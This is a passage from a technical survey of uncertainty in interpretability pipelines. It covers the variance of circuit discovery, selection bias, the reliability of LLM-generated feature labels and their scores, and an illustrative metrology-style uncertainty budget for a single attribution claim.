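Li then tested whether better predictions of feature values also give better predictions of the model's output, using subject–verb agreement and the first pair of dictionaries. Li inserted each graph's predicted feature values into the model, left the reconstruction error as it was before the intervention, and compared the resulting change in the model's preference for the correct verb with the true change. Over 4,893 interventions, the average error was 0.146 for the attribution graph, 0.285 for the margin graph, and 0.237 for a prediction of no change.

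This happens because the reconstruction error changes too. If one feature with a value of 3 replaces another with the same value, and their directions are perpendicular, the reconstruction moves by 3√2, or about 4.2, even if the activation has hardly moved. In the real model, an opposite change in the reconstruction error cancels most of this movement. The attribution graph omits both the switch and the opposite change, so its two mistakes partly cancel. The margin graph includes the switch but still omits the opposite change, so nothing offsets the remaining mistake.

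The same thing can happen in any pipeline whose stages have opposing errors. If one stage adds an error of +5 and another adds −4, the total is 1, and removing the second error raises the total to 5. Anyone who improves a stage therefore has to check the final output as well as the stage's own score. Li's result comes from one task and one pair of dictionaries, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. Avoiding conversion to features and back between layers is a better remedy than keeping the old graph. When Li predicted feature values two layers ahead, passing the change through the middle dictionary gave errors of 0.884 with the attribution graph and 0.999 with the margin graph. Keeping the change in the model's own activations until the last layer gave an error of 0.053.

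In circuit discovery too, a method can produce better circuits without having a smaller approximation error. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) compared two ways of scoring the 32,491 connections between components in GPT-2 small. Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the straight-line formula to each connection, and EAP-IG averages the gradient over five inputs between the contrasting prompt and the clean one. EAP-IG's error wasn't consistently smaller, but its circuits reproduced the model's behaviour as well as or better than EAP's on all six tasks. EAP-IG agreed better with exact patching about the few most important connections, which matter most to a small circuit.

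Leaving out one connection can make a circuit fail. On subject–verb agreement, EAP gave a low score to the connection from the input to the first MLP, and its circuits failed completely until they contained 1,000 connections. At 100 and 200 connections, nothing remained after Hanna and colleagues removed the parts that had lost their inputs or outputs. Even exact scores didn't always produce the best-performing circuits. On a task about categories, such as diamonds being gems, circuits from one version of EAP-IG performed better, possibly because they left out parts of the model that work against the right answer. If so, they perform well but describe the model badly.

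### Circuits as estimates

A circuit for a task is meant to describe the model's behaviour on all prompts of a certain kind, but researchers find it using only a sample of them. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) therefore treats circuit discovery as an estimation problem. Each connection's average effect over the sample is an estimate of its average effect over all such prompts, and a selection rule turns these estimates into a circuit.

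A connection's effect varies a great deal from prompt to prompt, even when researchers measure it exactly. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean, and with EAP it often exceeded the mean. An average over 1,000 prompts would still be fairly precise, since a standard deviation equal to the mean gives a standard error of about 3% of the mean. But connections within a few per cent of the cut-off could easily fall on the other side of it in a different sample of prompts.

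Méloux and colleagues repeated circuit discovery on many versions of the data and measured the overlap between circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. The average index was 0.561 when they resampled the same prompts with replacement, 0.790 with newly generated datasets and 0.799 with paraphrased prompts. Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.561 share about 72% of their connections.

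Resampling appears to do more damage than new data, which is odd because samples of the same size should vary about equally in both cases. The averages may not be comparable. For example, Méloux and colleagues didn't paraphrase the subject–verb task, on which the circuits reproduced the model's answers badly.

Analysts' choices can matter even more. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two settings of EAP-IG produced circuits of 10 and 28 connections for a task about years. The circuits shared only three connections, an overlap of 0.086, yet their answers differed from the full model's in 20% and 19% of cases. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resamples. But this overlap measure counts every connection equally, so a circuit whose core connections stay the same could fail the test if its other connections vary.

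### Resampling, rephrasing and single prompts

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, separate three kinds of variance. Resampling variance is the change in the circuit when researchers draw new prompts of the same kind, and better scores can reduce it. EAP-IG multiplies an average gradient by the total change in an activation. Wu, Tonin and Cevher use conductance, which multiplies each gradient by the change that occurs at that step:

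EAP-IG = (*a<sub>K</sub>* − *a*<sub>0</sub>) · (1/*K*) Σ *g<sub>k</sub>*,

conductance = Σ *g<sub>k</sub>*(*a*<sub>*k*+1</sub> − *a<sub>k</sub>*).

Here *a<sub>k</sub>* and *g<sub>k</sub>* are the activation and the gradient at step *k* of *K*. Suppose the activation stays at 0 during the first of two steps, when the gradient is 10, and rises to 1 during the second, when the gradient is 1. Conductance gives 1, which is the amount the activation contributed. EAP-IG gives 5.5, because it includes the gradient from the step in which the activation didn't change. Across four samples of 1,000 prompts, circuits based on conductance overlapped at least as much as those from EAP-IG, and often more.

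Variance from rephrasing is harder to reduce, because the model itself uses different connections for different sentence templates. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. In one case, a patch based on another prompt's circuit was meant to make plural verbs more likely but made the model favour singular ones. Méloux and colleagues found higher overlap under paraphrasing, possibly because they averaged over a whole dataset, which blends the circuits of its templates.

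A circuit found with one set of templates may fail on another. Wu, Tonin and Cevher conclude that a complete circuit for a task may even be unattainable, since the number of possible templates is unlimited. This doesn't quite follow, because many templates may share a few circuits, as the two groups suggest. Training models to have few non-zero weights didn't clearly solve the problem, because their circuits overlapped more across unrelated tasks as well as across templates.

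Sample-wise variance is the variation in how well one circuit reproduces the model on different prompts. Wu, Tonin and Cevher measure it with

unfaithfulness = |1 − *Q*<sub>circuit</sub> / *Q*<sub>model</sub>|,

where each *Q* is the change in the output measure between the contrasting prompt and the clean one. Like the faithfulness score for the earlier circuits, it can become very large when the denominator is near zero. A gap of 0.2 between circuit and model gives an unfaithfulness of 20 if the model's output changes by 0.01, but a larger gap of 0.3 gives only 0.375 if it changes by 0.8. The experiments showed this pattern. Prompts with a small *Q*<sub>model</sub> tended to have worse unfaithfulness but smaller absolute gaps, so Wu, Tonin and Cevher call this variance largely benign.

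Their argument is convincing for the extreme scores, but some of the variance reflects real failures. They also found that when the model's output changes little, importance is spread over more connections, so a circuit of fixed size captures a smaller share of that importance. In the Gemma-2-2B replication described earlier, a circuit still failed on about half of the prompts after the researchers removed those with a near-zero denominator.

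### Selecting and testing on the same prompts

Selection causes another error when researchers choose a component and test it on the same data. Suppose they examine 1,000 components that have no effect on average. Each measured effect has a standard deviation of 0.1 across prompts, so its average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 0.01. If the averages are independent, the largest will be about 0.032 by chance. That is more than three standard errors above zero, so the component looks highly significant when tested on the same 100 prompts. On 100 new prompts, its average would probably be close to zero. Exact patching does not prevent this error, because its measurements are exact only for the prompts in the sample.

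Statisticians call this double dipping. In *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) simulated its effect on ordinary 90% confidence intervals for the highest-scoring candidate. The interval contained the true value less than 1% of the time when no candidate had a real effect, 78% of the time with a medium signal and 89% with a strong one. Double dipping therefore matters little for a circuit's most obvious parts but much more for those near the cut-off.

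Selection also affects whole graphs. *Valid Inference After Causal Discovery* (2022) examines what happens when researchers use the same dataset to choose a causal graph and to estimate the effects in it. With ten variables, the error rate exceeded its nominal level even with 10,000 data points. Researchers who study neural networks can intervene on each connection directly, which helps, but they also choose from thousands of connections.

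The simplest remedy is sample splitting, which means selecting on one part of the data and testing on the rest. An equal split makes the standard error of the test √2 times as large as it would be with all the data, but interpretability researchers can often offset this by generating more prompts. The test prompts should include new templates, because a random split of prompts from one template can only show that the circuit works for that template. The split also has to cover every stage. If researchers adjust a cut-off after seeing the test results, they have used the test prompts for selection as well.

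Selective inference uses the same data twice but corrects for the selection. *A Selective Approach to Internal Inference* (2015) explains the idea with a coin. Someone sees eight heads in nine tosses and only then decides to test for a bias towards heads. A fair coin gives at least eight heads with a probability of 0.020. But the person would have tested for a bias towards tails if most tosses had been tails, so the right figure is the probability of at least eight heads given that most tosses were heads, which is 0.039.

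For the highest-scoring component, the correction depends on the runner-up's score. Suppose the top component's average is 3.2 standard errors above zero, which ordinarily gives a *p*-value of 0.0007. The corrected value is the chance that a component with no effect would score at least 3.2, given that it beat the runner-up. If the runner-up scored 1.0, this is 0.004, and the evidence is still strong. If the runner-up scored 3.0, it is 0.51, and almost no evidence remains. Confidence intervals corrected in this way can also become extremely wide when the top two scores are close, as Neufeld and colleagues note. The method is therefore least informative about components near the cut-off, where new prompts would help most. It also requires a precisely stated selection rule, so analysts who picked out interesting graphs by eye can't use it, though they can still use sample splitting.

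## Descriptions written and scored by language models

After the numerical stages select features, an explainer describes them and a scorer grades the descriptions. In later stages, researchers often rely on these scores to decide which features to trust.

### From passages to a score

Labelling starts with searching a large body of text for passages that activate a feature. The explainer typically reads about ten of these passages and writes a sentence or two describing the feature. Passages with the strongest activations tend to produce short, specific descriptions that miss weaker uses of the feature, while a sample from all levels of activation can produce descriptions that are too broad. Ideally, the scorer then works on passages that the explainer hasn't seen.

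The table sets out four common scores.

| Score | Scorer's task | Calculation | Result of guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Estimate the activation at each token | Pearson correlation with the real activations | 0 |
| Detection | Decide whether the feature is active anywhere in a passage | AUC | 0.5 |
| Fuzzing | Decide whether the marked tokens fit the description | AUC | 0.5 |
| Purity | Rate how clearly a passage expresses the described concept, from 0 to 2 | Average precision | Share of passages with the concept |

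When the scorer answers only yes or no, the AUC equals the balanced accuracy, which is the average of the scorer's accuracies on positive and negative examples. Detection and fuzzing can give the same description different scores. If a feature is active only on the word "oven", the description "text about cooking" may score well on detection and badly on fuzzing.

Purity reverses the usual test by treating the scorer's ratings as the truth. It leaves out passages rated 1 and ranks the rest by the feature's real activation. If the three passages with the concept rank first, second and fourth, the precision at those ranks is 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, which gives an average precision of 0.92.

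### How much the scores vary

Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much these scores depend on choices that have little to do with the feature. They studied SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and the Swiss model Apertus-8B, and aimed for about 250 features in each experiment. They varied four things separately:

- the corpus: two collections of general web text, Wikipedia, or computer code
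- the draw: five random selections of ten passages from each feature's 100 most activating
- the explainer: Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini
- the wording: the original description or one of three paraphrases

Gemini Flash did all the scoring, so the results don't include the effect of changing the scorer.

Their main measure is the intraclass correlation,

ICC = σ²<sub>between</sub> / (σ²<sub>between</sub> + σ²<sub>within</sub>),

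where σ²<sub>between</sub> is the variance between features and σ²<sub>within</sub> is the variance of a single feature's score when the chosen factor changes. An ICC of 1 means that each feature keeps its score. By convention, a value below 0.5 is poor and a value above 0.75 is good. An estimate can fall slightly below zero if two scores for the same feature are no more alike than scores for different features. Each cell gives the ICC for Pythia and then for Apertus.

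| What varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

A low ICC across corpora may reflect a real difference in how a feature behaves, for example between code and an encyclopedia. That explanation doesn't apply to random draws from the same corpus. For one Pythia feature, all five draws led to nearly identical descriptions of algebraic expressions, but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, so the passages used for scoring must have caused most of the variation.

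For simulation on Pythia, van der Ben and colleagues attribute 59% of the variance to the draw and under 7% to the SAE's architecture. A table in the same paper gives 50% and 2%. The paper's shares add up to about 100% without including differences between features, so they show how large the listed sources are relative to one another, but not how much of the total variance each explains.

The size of the draw effect may also be specific to this experiment. Across the five draws, the average simulation score was 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 on Pythia, and 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13 on Apertus. With 159 or more features per draw, independent sampling should change the average by only a few hundredths, and it wouldn't produce the same pattern on two models. Perhaps a fixed random seed selected the same ranks from every feature's list. With the published prompt, the scorer also gives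 one number per text instead of one per token, and a correlation over so few numbers is noisy.

SAEs can differ in quality even though the shares for architecture are small. With the other choices fixed, the average simulation score on Pythia was 0.76 for a standard SAE and 0.60 for a Matryoshka SAE, which nests smaller dictionaries inside a larger one. Comparisons between papers that used different passages are much less reliable.

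### Stable averages and unstable rankings

Detection is the clearest example of a misleading average. Its mean on Pythia stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 in all five draws, but the top ten features in one draw shared less than one feature on average with the top ten in another, only about twice the overlap expected by chance. On Apertus, the overlap was no better than chance. When only the wording changed, about nine of the top ten features on Pythia stayed the same.

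The detection test is too coarse to rank individual features. It uses yes-or-no answers on ten active and ten inactive passages, so each answer changes a feature's score by 0.05. The standard deviation between features was also about 0.05. Many features therefore tie, and one different answer can move a feature far up or down the ranking.

This matters when a later stage keeps only the top features. In a simple model of random error, a feature's expected distance from the average in a new draw is its old distance times the ICC. With an ICC of 0.18, a feature that scored 0.10 above the average should score only about 0.02 above it next time. Averaging over *n* draws raises the reliability to

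*n* · ICC / (1 + (*n* − 1) · ICC),

so reaching 0.75 would take about 14 draws.

Sampling more examples from the same corpus won't correct a description that depends on the corpus. The description of one Apertus feature changed with the corpus: headings and titles for the first web collection, physical properties for the second, attributed statements for Wikipedia, and assembly language for the code. The four simulation scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.82. A project that used only one of these corpora would get a plausible label with a decent score, and would have no sign that the label was too narrow.

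### High scores without a description

In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) tested whether a high score shows that the description helped the scorer, using simple rules that ignore both the description and the words of the passage. The table compares these rules with language models on the same tests. Fuzzing scores are balanced accuracies, and simulation scores are correlations.

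| Test | Rule | Rule's score | Language model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, 500 GPT-2 small features | Say yes if the middle token has a mark | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| Fuzzing, 12 Gemma-2-2B features | Use only the number of marks | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| Simulation, 400 GPT-2 XL neurons | Predict activity throughout the first five passages | 0.227 | 0.160 |
| Simulation, 49 GPT-2 small features, excerpts cut at random | Predict activity at the best fixed position | 0.015 | 0.331 |

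The fuzzing tests came from Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. For GPT-2 small, the active examples were 17-token excerpts, and in 91.3% of them the activation peaked on the middle token. The site's code marked different tokens in the inactive examples, so the position of the marks revealed which examples were active. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the code. If the marks in the inactive examples were placed at random instead, the middle-token rule would score 0.880, and its lead would no longer be statistically clear. Counting the marks avoids most of this uncertainty. It scored 0.969, because inactive examples had 3.6 marks on average and active ones had 1.9.

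Chen also gives an exact limit for such rules. If *P*<sub>+</sub> and *P*<sub>−</sub> are the distributions of marks in active and inactive examples, no rule that reads only the marks can have a balanced accuracy above

½(1 + TV(*P*<sub>+</sub>, *P*<sub>−</sub>)),

where TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of outcomes. If the middle token has a mark in 90% of active examples and 10% of inactive ones, a rule based on that token alone scores 0.9. If the distributions are identical, every such rule scores 0.5. Drawing the marks in inactive examples from the same distribution as those in active ones would therefore close the loophole, but Chen didn't build such a test. Detection in SAEBench, a benchmark for SAEs, avoids the problem because its passages have no marks.

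The simulation rule for GPT-2 XL worked because OpenAI's files list each neuron's five most activating passages first. GPT-4, which produced the published predictions, didn't see this order, so it couldn't have used it. The result still makes GPT-4's score of 0.160 less impressive, because someone who knew each passage's average activation but nothing about individual tokens would score 0.288.

However, language models can use descriptions when the test requires them to. On the excerpts cut at random positions, Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers, scored 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones. The open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.194 and 0.019 respectively. Shuffling descriptions among features is a control that would be easy to add to any labelling pipeline.

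The shortcuts seem to distort the features' scores more than their ranking. Jev scored higher on Neuronpedia's excerpts than on the random ones for 44 of the 49 features, but the two sets ranked the features similarly (Spearman correlation 0.73). Using a fixed cut-off, such as keeping every feature that scores above 0.8, is therefore riskier than ranking features with a single test set. The shortcuts pose a greater risk if researchers train a scorer on these excerpts. A small model that Chen trained on them without any descriptions scored 83% as high as the same model trained with descriptions.

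### Sorting failures by source

DECODE, a system by Kim and colleagues, helps people distinguish failures of the dictionary from failures of the explainer. In its case study, three researchers used it on all 16,384 features of an SAE for Gemma-2-9B. For each feature, they had example passages, descriptions from three language models and three scores for each description.

The researchers first compared similar features to find cases where one concept had been split arbitrarily, then judged the descriptions, and finally sorted the failures by cause. Each session included about two hours of labelling, in which the researchers assigned final categories by hand to 88, 85 and 106 features. A classifier trained on each researcher's decisions labelled the rest.

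| Category | Source of failure | Researcher 1 | Researcher 2 | Researcher 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | None | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| No coherent pattern | Dictionary | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |
| Arbitrary split | Dictionary | 57 | 18 | 42 |
| Missed spelling or wording pattern | Explainer | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Missed topic or context | Explainer | 731 | 243 | 590 |

The dictionary accounts for 84% to 90% of the failures in these totals. If that is right, better explainers would fix only a small part of the problem for this SAE. The labels for individual features are much less reliable than the totals. The researchers' own decisions had an average F1 of 0.60 to 0.65 across the five categories when scored against the reference labels for 233 features, while the classifiers' labels had 0.23 to 0.29.

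The method may also attribute too many failures to the dictionary. A researcher chose "no coherent pattern" after seeing no pattern in the passages and little agreement among the explainers, so a real pattern that everyone overlooked would count as a dictionary failure. One researcher remarked that spelling patterns were easier to miss than patterns of meaning. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that features best understood by their effect on the output may need their own category.

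Arbitrary splits were rare, but they show why scores for single features aren't enough. One feature was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which had its own feature. This resembles feature absorption. Each feature had an accurate description, and a researcher saw the problem only by comparing the two.

### Errors that explainer and scorer share

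Kim and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B both as one of the explainers and as the scorer. They argue that this causes little bias because the scorer classifies passages rather than grading descriptions. This argument is reasonable for detection and fuzzing, where the feature's real activations determine the correct answers. It doesn't apply to purity, where the scorer's own ratings are treated as the correct answers.

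Even with real activations, a wrong description can pass if none of the test passages expose the mistake. Suppose a feature is active on "bank" only when the word refers to a river, and the explainer describes it as "the word bank". If one random passage in 1,000 mentions a financial bank, a set of 50 inactive passages has about a 5% chance of including one. The description will usually get a perfect score, even if a better model does the scoring.

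Other mistakes go undetected because the scorer interprets the description the same way the explainer does. In the earlier example from a random network, the explainer described a feature for the token "Stark" in terms of people or entities with authority. A scorer that also associates the name with authority may accept the "Stark" passages and reject most others, which would give the false description a high score.

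If 20% of descriptions are wrong and the scorer approves 20% of those, then 4% of all descriptions are wrong but approved. If the scorer tends to make the same errors as the explainer and approves 80% of the wrong descriptions, the figure rises to 16%. Testing the scorer on other models' mistakes could miss this difference. An uncertainty budget has to include it as a correlation between the explainer's errors and the scorer's.

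Related models seem to judge alike. In *C²R* (2026), a study of SAE training, GPT-5 mini's judgements of descriptions correlated at 0.74 with human judgements and at 0.81 to 0.94 with those of the larger GPT-5. Either shared errors between the models or inconsistency among the human judges could explain why the models agreed more with each other.

Delisle and Tan reduced the risk by having a Qwen model and a Mistral model each write descriptions and test the other's. They also included harder negative examples, in which the feature was inactive but another feature with a similar direction was active. These examples address the river-bank problem more directly than a second model does, because both models can easily overlook the same missing case.

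Another remedy is to collect new evidence from the network. In *From Input to Output* (2026), a language model writes prompts that should activate the feature if the description is right, and closely related prompts that should not. The researchers then run the network on both sets and measure the feature's actual activation. A language model still chooses the prompts, so any distinction they don't cover remains untested.

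### What agreement among explainers can show

DECODE measures agreement by splitting the three explainers' descriptions of a feature into phrases and grouping phrases with similar meanings. If all three explainers give the same single phrase, the agreement score is 1. If two give the same phrase and the third gives a different one, the score is 1/3.

Agreement between explainers is good evidence that a description doesn't depend on one model's habits or on chance in its sampling. Disagreement suggests that the passages are ambiguous or have no common pattern. But explainers that read the same passages can all make the same mistake. Three explainers that saw only computer code would probably all have described the Apertus feature above as assembly language. They could also agree on a description of the "sta" feature that misses the exception.

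A person's judgement is also less independent after reading the models' answers. One researcher in the DECODE study read the shared phrase "missing" before the passages, looked for that pattern, found few matches and rejected the description. The researcher later looked more closely, found paraphrases such as "citation omitted" and reversed the decision, then reversed two others in the same way. The other two researchers, who studied the passages first, showed no such effect. Three people are too few to measure the size of the effect, but reading the passages first takes no extra work.

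### Labels in attribution graphs

In the circuit pipeline, a later stage uses the descriptions to group the nodes of an attribution graph into named parts. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used GPT-5 mini for both the descriptions and the grouping. The model described each feature from five passages and the tokens the feature promotes or suppresses, then used these descriptions to group the features.

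GPT-5 mini's groups were compared with human ones on 15 graphs. In one test, a language model had to pick a group's member from ten feature descriptions. The automatic groups scored 93.4% and the human groups 66.6%. In the other test, the model had to pick the five passages out of ten that activated the group's features, and the scores were nearly equal, at 83.2% for the automatic groups and 81.8% for the human ones. The automatic groups' advantage on the first test is partly circular, because GPT-5 mini formed them from the same kind of descriptions. If it wrongly describes three features as being about rivers and groups them, the group will look coherent in a test based on descriptions. The second test is more informative because it uses real activations.

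The automatic groups captured some known structure. They included the intermediate step for 97 of 100 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", where the step is Texas. But on arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to show the known mechanism.

Arora and colleagues generate several descriptions of each group and keep the one with the highest score. This can improve a description, but it is another case of double dipping. If five descriptions are equally good and each score has a random error of 0.1, the best score will be about 0.12 too high on average.

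Probe prompting names and groups features by fixed rules instead of written descriptions. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) use a language model to write four or five variations on the original prompt, then measure each feature's activation on them and apply the rules to assign its role and name. For example, a feature counts as a detector for one word if its activation peaks on that word in at least 80% of the variations and never on another word. One feature seemed to respond to "is" in the Dallas prompt, but across the variations it peaked on different small words just before "capital", so the rules named it "Say (capital)".

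To test the groups, Birardi and Paulo suppressed the features named after one answer and its clues, and amplified those for another. The table gives the percentage of pairs for which the new answer appeared. One baseline used random features from the same layers, and the other used the most influential features in the graph.

| Question | Named groups | Random features | Most influential features |
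|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 72.8 | 0.7 | 4.2 |
| Authors of books | 77.8 | 0.0 | 4.4 |
| Company founders | 41.7 | 7.6 | 1.1 |
| Painters' first names | 18.9 | 1.1 | 7.1 |

The names are therefore informative about what the features do, though much less so for painters than for capitals. When Dallas was the target, swaps using the automatic groups succeeded for 40 of the 49 other states, compared with 38 for the human groups. The human groups covered only the Dallas side of each swap, because nobody had labelled the other graphs by hand.

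Fixed rules make a label easier to trace, but they bring back the problem of choosing thresholds. Birardi and Paulo adjusted theirs on pilot graphs and didn't measure how much a 10% or 20% shift would change the groups. The swaps also test the groups more than the individual labels. A swap counted as successful if any of seven combinations of the clue, the intermediate step and the answer worked. For state capitals, changing all three was the best choice for only 15% of pairs. Amplifying the "Austin" features alone may produce that answer even if the "Texas" label is wrong.

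## An uncertainty budget for a whole pipeline

Researchers measure the errors of different stages in different units, such as unexplained variance for a dictionary, overlap for a circuit and AUC for a label, so adding the numbers together would be meaningless. Measurement scientists handle the same problem with an uncertainty budget, a table that converts every source of error into its effect on one final number.

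The standard rules come from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), whose *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008) is better known as the Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement, or GUM. JCGM's newer introduction, *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023), notes that a measurement can be an essentially computational process, so an attribution score is not excluded just because a computer calculates it.

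### The uncertainty of one input

An uncertainty budget starts by defining the measurand, the quantity being measured. The error of a result is its difference from the measurand's true value, and it cannot be known exactly. The uncertainty describes the spread of values that could reasonably be true. When expressed as a standard deviation, this spread is called the standard uncertainty, *u*.

Few measurands come straight from an instrument. Most are calculated from other quantities through a measurement model,

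*Y* = *f*(*X*<sub>1</sub>, *X*<sub>2</sub>, …, *X<sub>N</sub>*),

and each input needs its own standard uncertainty. JCGM distinguishes two ways of finding it. A Type A evaluation uses statistics from repeated observations. If *n* independent observations have a standard deviation *s*, their average has the standard uncertainty

*u* = *s*/√*n*.

A Type B evaluation uses any other information, such as earlier data, a manufacturer's specification or expert judgement. For example, a handbook may list the thermal expansion of copper as 16.52 millionths per degree, with an error that should not exceed 0.40. If every value within a distance *a* of the estimate is equally likely, the standard uncertainty is *a*/√3, which is 0.23 here. If values near the middle are more likely, a triangular distribution gives *a*/√6.

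A well-founded judgement may be more reliable than a Type A evaluation based on a handful of reruns. A standard deviation calculated from ten observations has a relative uncertainty of 24%, and one calculated from 50 still has an uncertainty of 10%.

Type A and Type B don't correspond to random and systematic error. JCGM avoids classifying uncertainties as random or systematic, because a random component in one measurement can become systematic in the next measurement that uses its result. For example, the uncertainty from a sparse dictionary's random starting weights becomes systematic in any project that trains only one dictionary.

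### The law of propagation

The next step is to work out how much each input affects the result. The sensitivity coefficient *c<sub>i</sub>* = ∂*f*/∂*x<sub>i</sub>* is the change in the result per unit of change in input *i*. If nobody can write *f* as a formula, researchers can measure *c<sub>i</sub>* by changing one input and holding the others constant. The law of propagation of uncertainty then gives the combined standard uncertainty *u*<sub>c</sub>:

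*u*<sub>c</sub>² = Σ *c<sub>i</sub>*²*u<sub>i</sub>*² + 2 Σ<sub>*i*<*j*</sub> *c<sub>i</sub>c<sub>j</sub>u<sub>i</sub>u<sub>j</sub>r<sub>ij</sub>*.

Here *r<sub>ij</sub>* is the correlation between the errors in inputs *i* and *j*. If the inputs are independent, the second sum is zero. If the model is also a simple product, the squares of the relative uncertainties add up:

(*u*<sub>c</sub>/*y*)² = Σ (*u<sub>i</sub>*/*x<sub>i</sub>*)².

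The correlation terms can matter more than the rest of the formula. JCGM gives the example of ten 1,000-ohm resistors in series, all calibrated against the same standard resistor. The standard has an uncertainty of 0.1 ohms, and any error in it affects all ten in the same direction, so the total has an uncertainty of 1 ohm. Treating the ten errors as independent would give only 0.32 ohms.

To report a range, people multiply the combined uncertainty by a coverage factor *k*, usually between 2 and 3. With *k* = 2, the range contains about 95% of the plausible values if their distribution is roughly normal.

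The law assumes that *f* is nearly linear over the range of the uncertainties. *Uncertainty Propagation in XAI* applied a version of the law to single explanations, and that version's failure on handwritten digits shows that the assumption needs checking.

### A budget for one claim

Suppose the circuit pipeline produces an attribution graph for the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", and an analyst wants to report how much of the influence on the answer "Austin" comes from features about Texas. The measurand is the share of the output's influence that these features carry. A simple measurement model is

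*Y* = *C* × *S* × *L*.

- *C*, coverage by features, is the share of all influence that comes from features instead of error nodes.
- *S*, the measured share, is the part of the features' influence that belongs to features labelled as being about Texas.
- *L*, label correctness, is the influence of features that really are about Texas divided by the influence of features with that label.

The intermediate totals cancel, so the product is the influence of the real Texas features divided by all influence. *L* is below 1 if the explainer gave the Texas label to other features, and it can exceed 1 if the explainer missed some Texas features.

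The numbers in the table are illustrative, not measurements.

| Factor | Estimate | Basis for the uncertainty | Relative standard uncertainty | Share of total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, *C* | 0.8 | Type B: between 0.6 and 1.0, more likely near the middle | 10% | 9% |
| Measured share, *S* | 0.5 | Type A: ten reruns with a standard deviation of 0.32 | 20% | 36% |
| Label correctness, *L* | 0.7 | Type B: anywhere between 0.4 and 1.0 | 25% | 56% |
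| Result, *Y* | 0.28 | Product of independent factors | 34% | |

The last figure is √(0.10² + 0.20² + 0.25²) = 0.335. The standard uncertainty is about 0.09, and the range at *k* = 2 is 0.09 to 0.47. A claim that Texas features carry about a quarter of the influence would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about a tenth to nearly half.

The budget also shows which stage to improve. Halving the uncertainty of the labels would lower the total from 34% to 26%. Knowing the coverage exactly would lower it only to 32%, because squaring shrinks small contributions relative to large ones. With these numbers, a team would gain very little precision from building a better dictionary.

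Published work could supply some of the inputs. For coverage, researchers report completeness and replacement scores. The same transcoder on Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 0.90 for completeness but 0.62 for replacement, so the measurand's definition has to specify which kind of influence counts. For the measured share, Méloux and colleagues found that a connection's effect in GPT-2 small often varied across prompts by about half its mean. If that held for groups of features, an average over six prompts would have a relative uncertainty of 0.5/√6, or about 20%, but it would describe the typical prompt rather than the one being studied.

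Label correctness is the hardest entry to fill in. Detection and fuzzing scores don't measure the share of influence that comes from correctly labeled features. To measure that, people would have to check a sample of labels that includes more influential features more often.

### When errors have a common cause

If the errors in all three factors were fully correlated, the relative uncertainties would add, and the total would be 10 + 20 + 25 = 55%. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, it would be 46%. Testing only on easy prompts could cause such a correlation, because a team that estimated all three factors that way would probably overestimate all of them for a harder prompt.

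The correlation between *S* and *L* can also be negative. A lenient explainer gives the Texas label to more features, which raises *S*, but more of those labels are wrong, which lowers *L*. If researchers check the labels again for every run, the two changes partly cancel. With a correlation of −0.5, the total uncertainty would be 25%, which is lower than if *S* and *L* were independent. If researchers reuse a value of *L* from an earlier check, the changes don't cancel. JCGM recommends treating a common cause as a separate input where possible, which removes the correlation from the remaining inputs.

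Correlation matters within a stage too. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), a graph for a short factual prompt in Gemma-2-2B routinely contains 600 to 5,000 features. Suppose 50 equally influential ones have the Texas label, and each label is correct with probability 0.7. The variance of the correct share is

*u*² = (0.7 × 0.3 / 50) × (1 + 49*r*),

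where *r* is the correlation between any two labels' errors. If the errors are independent, the relative uncertainty is only 9%. A correlation of just 0.1 raises it to 22%, and more features would hardly reduce it. The labels resemble the ten resistors, with a single explainer in place of the standard.

### What an uncorrected systematic error adds

JCGM assumes that people have corrected the result for every significant systematic effect they recognise. Each correction has its own uncertainty, which goes into the budget. Widening the reported range instead of correcting the result is bad practice, because the range stays centred on a value known to be wrong.

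Suppose a check shows that the result of 0.28 is too high by 0.084, or 30% of its value, because the pipeline attributes to Texas features some influence that comes from elsewhere. The corrected result is 0.196. If the analyst reports 0.28 anyway, the typical (root-mean-square) error is √(0.335² + 0.30²) = 45% of the reported value, up from 34%.

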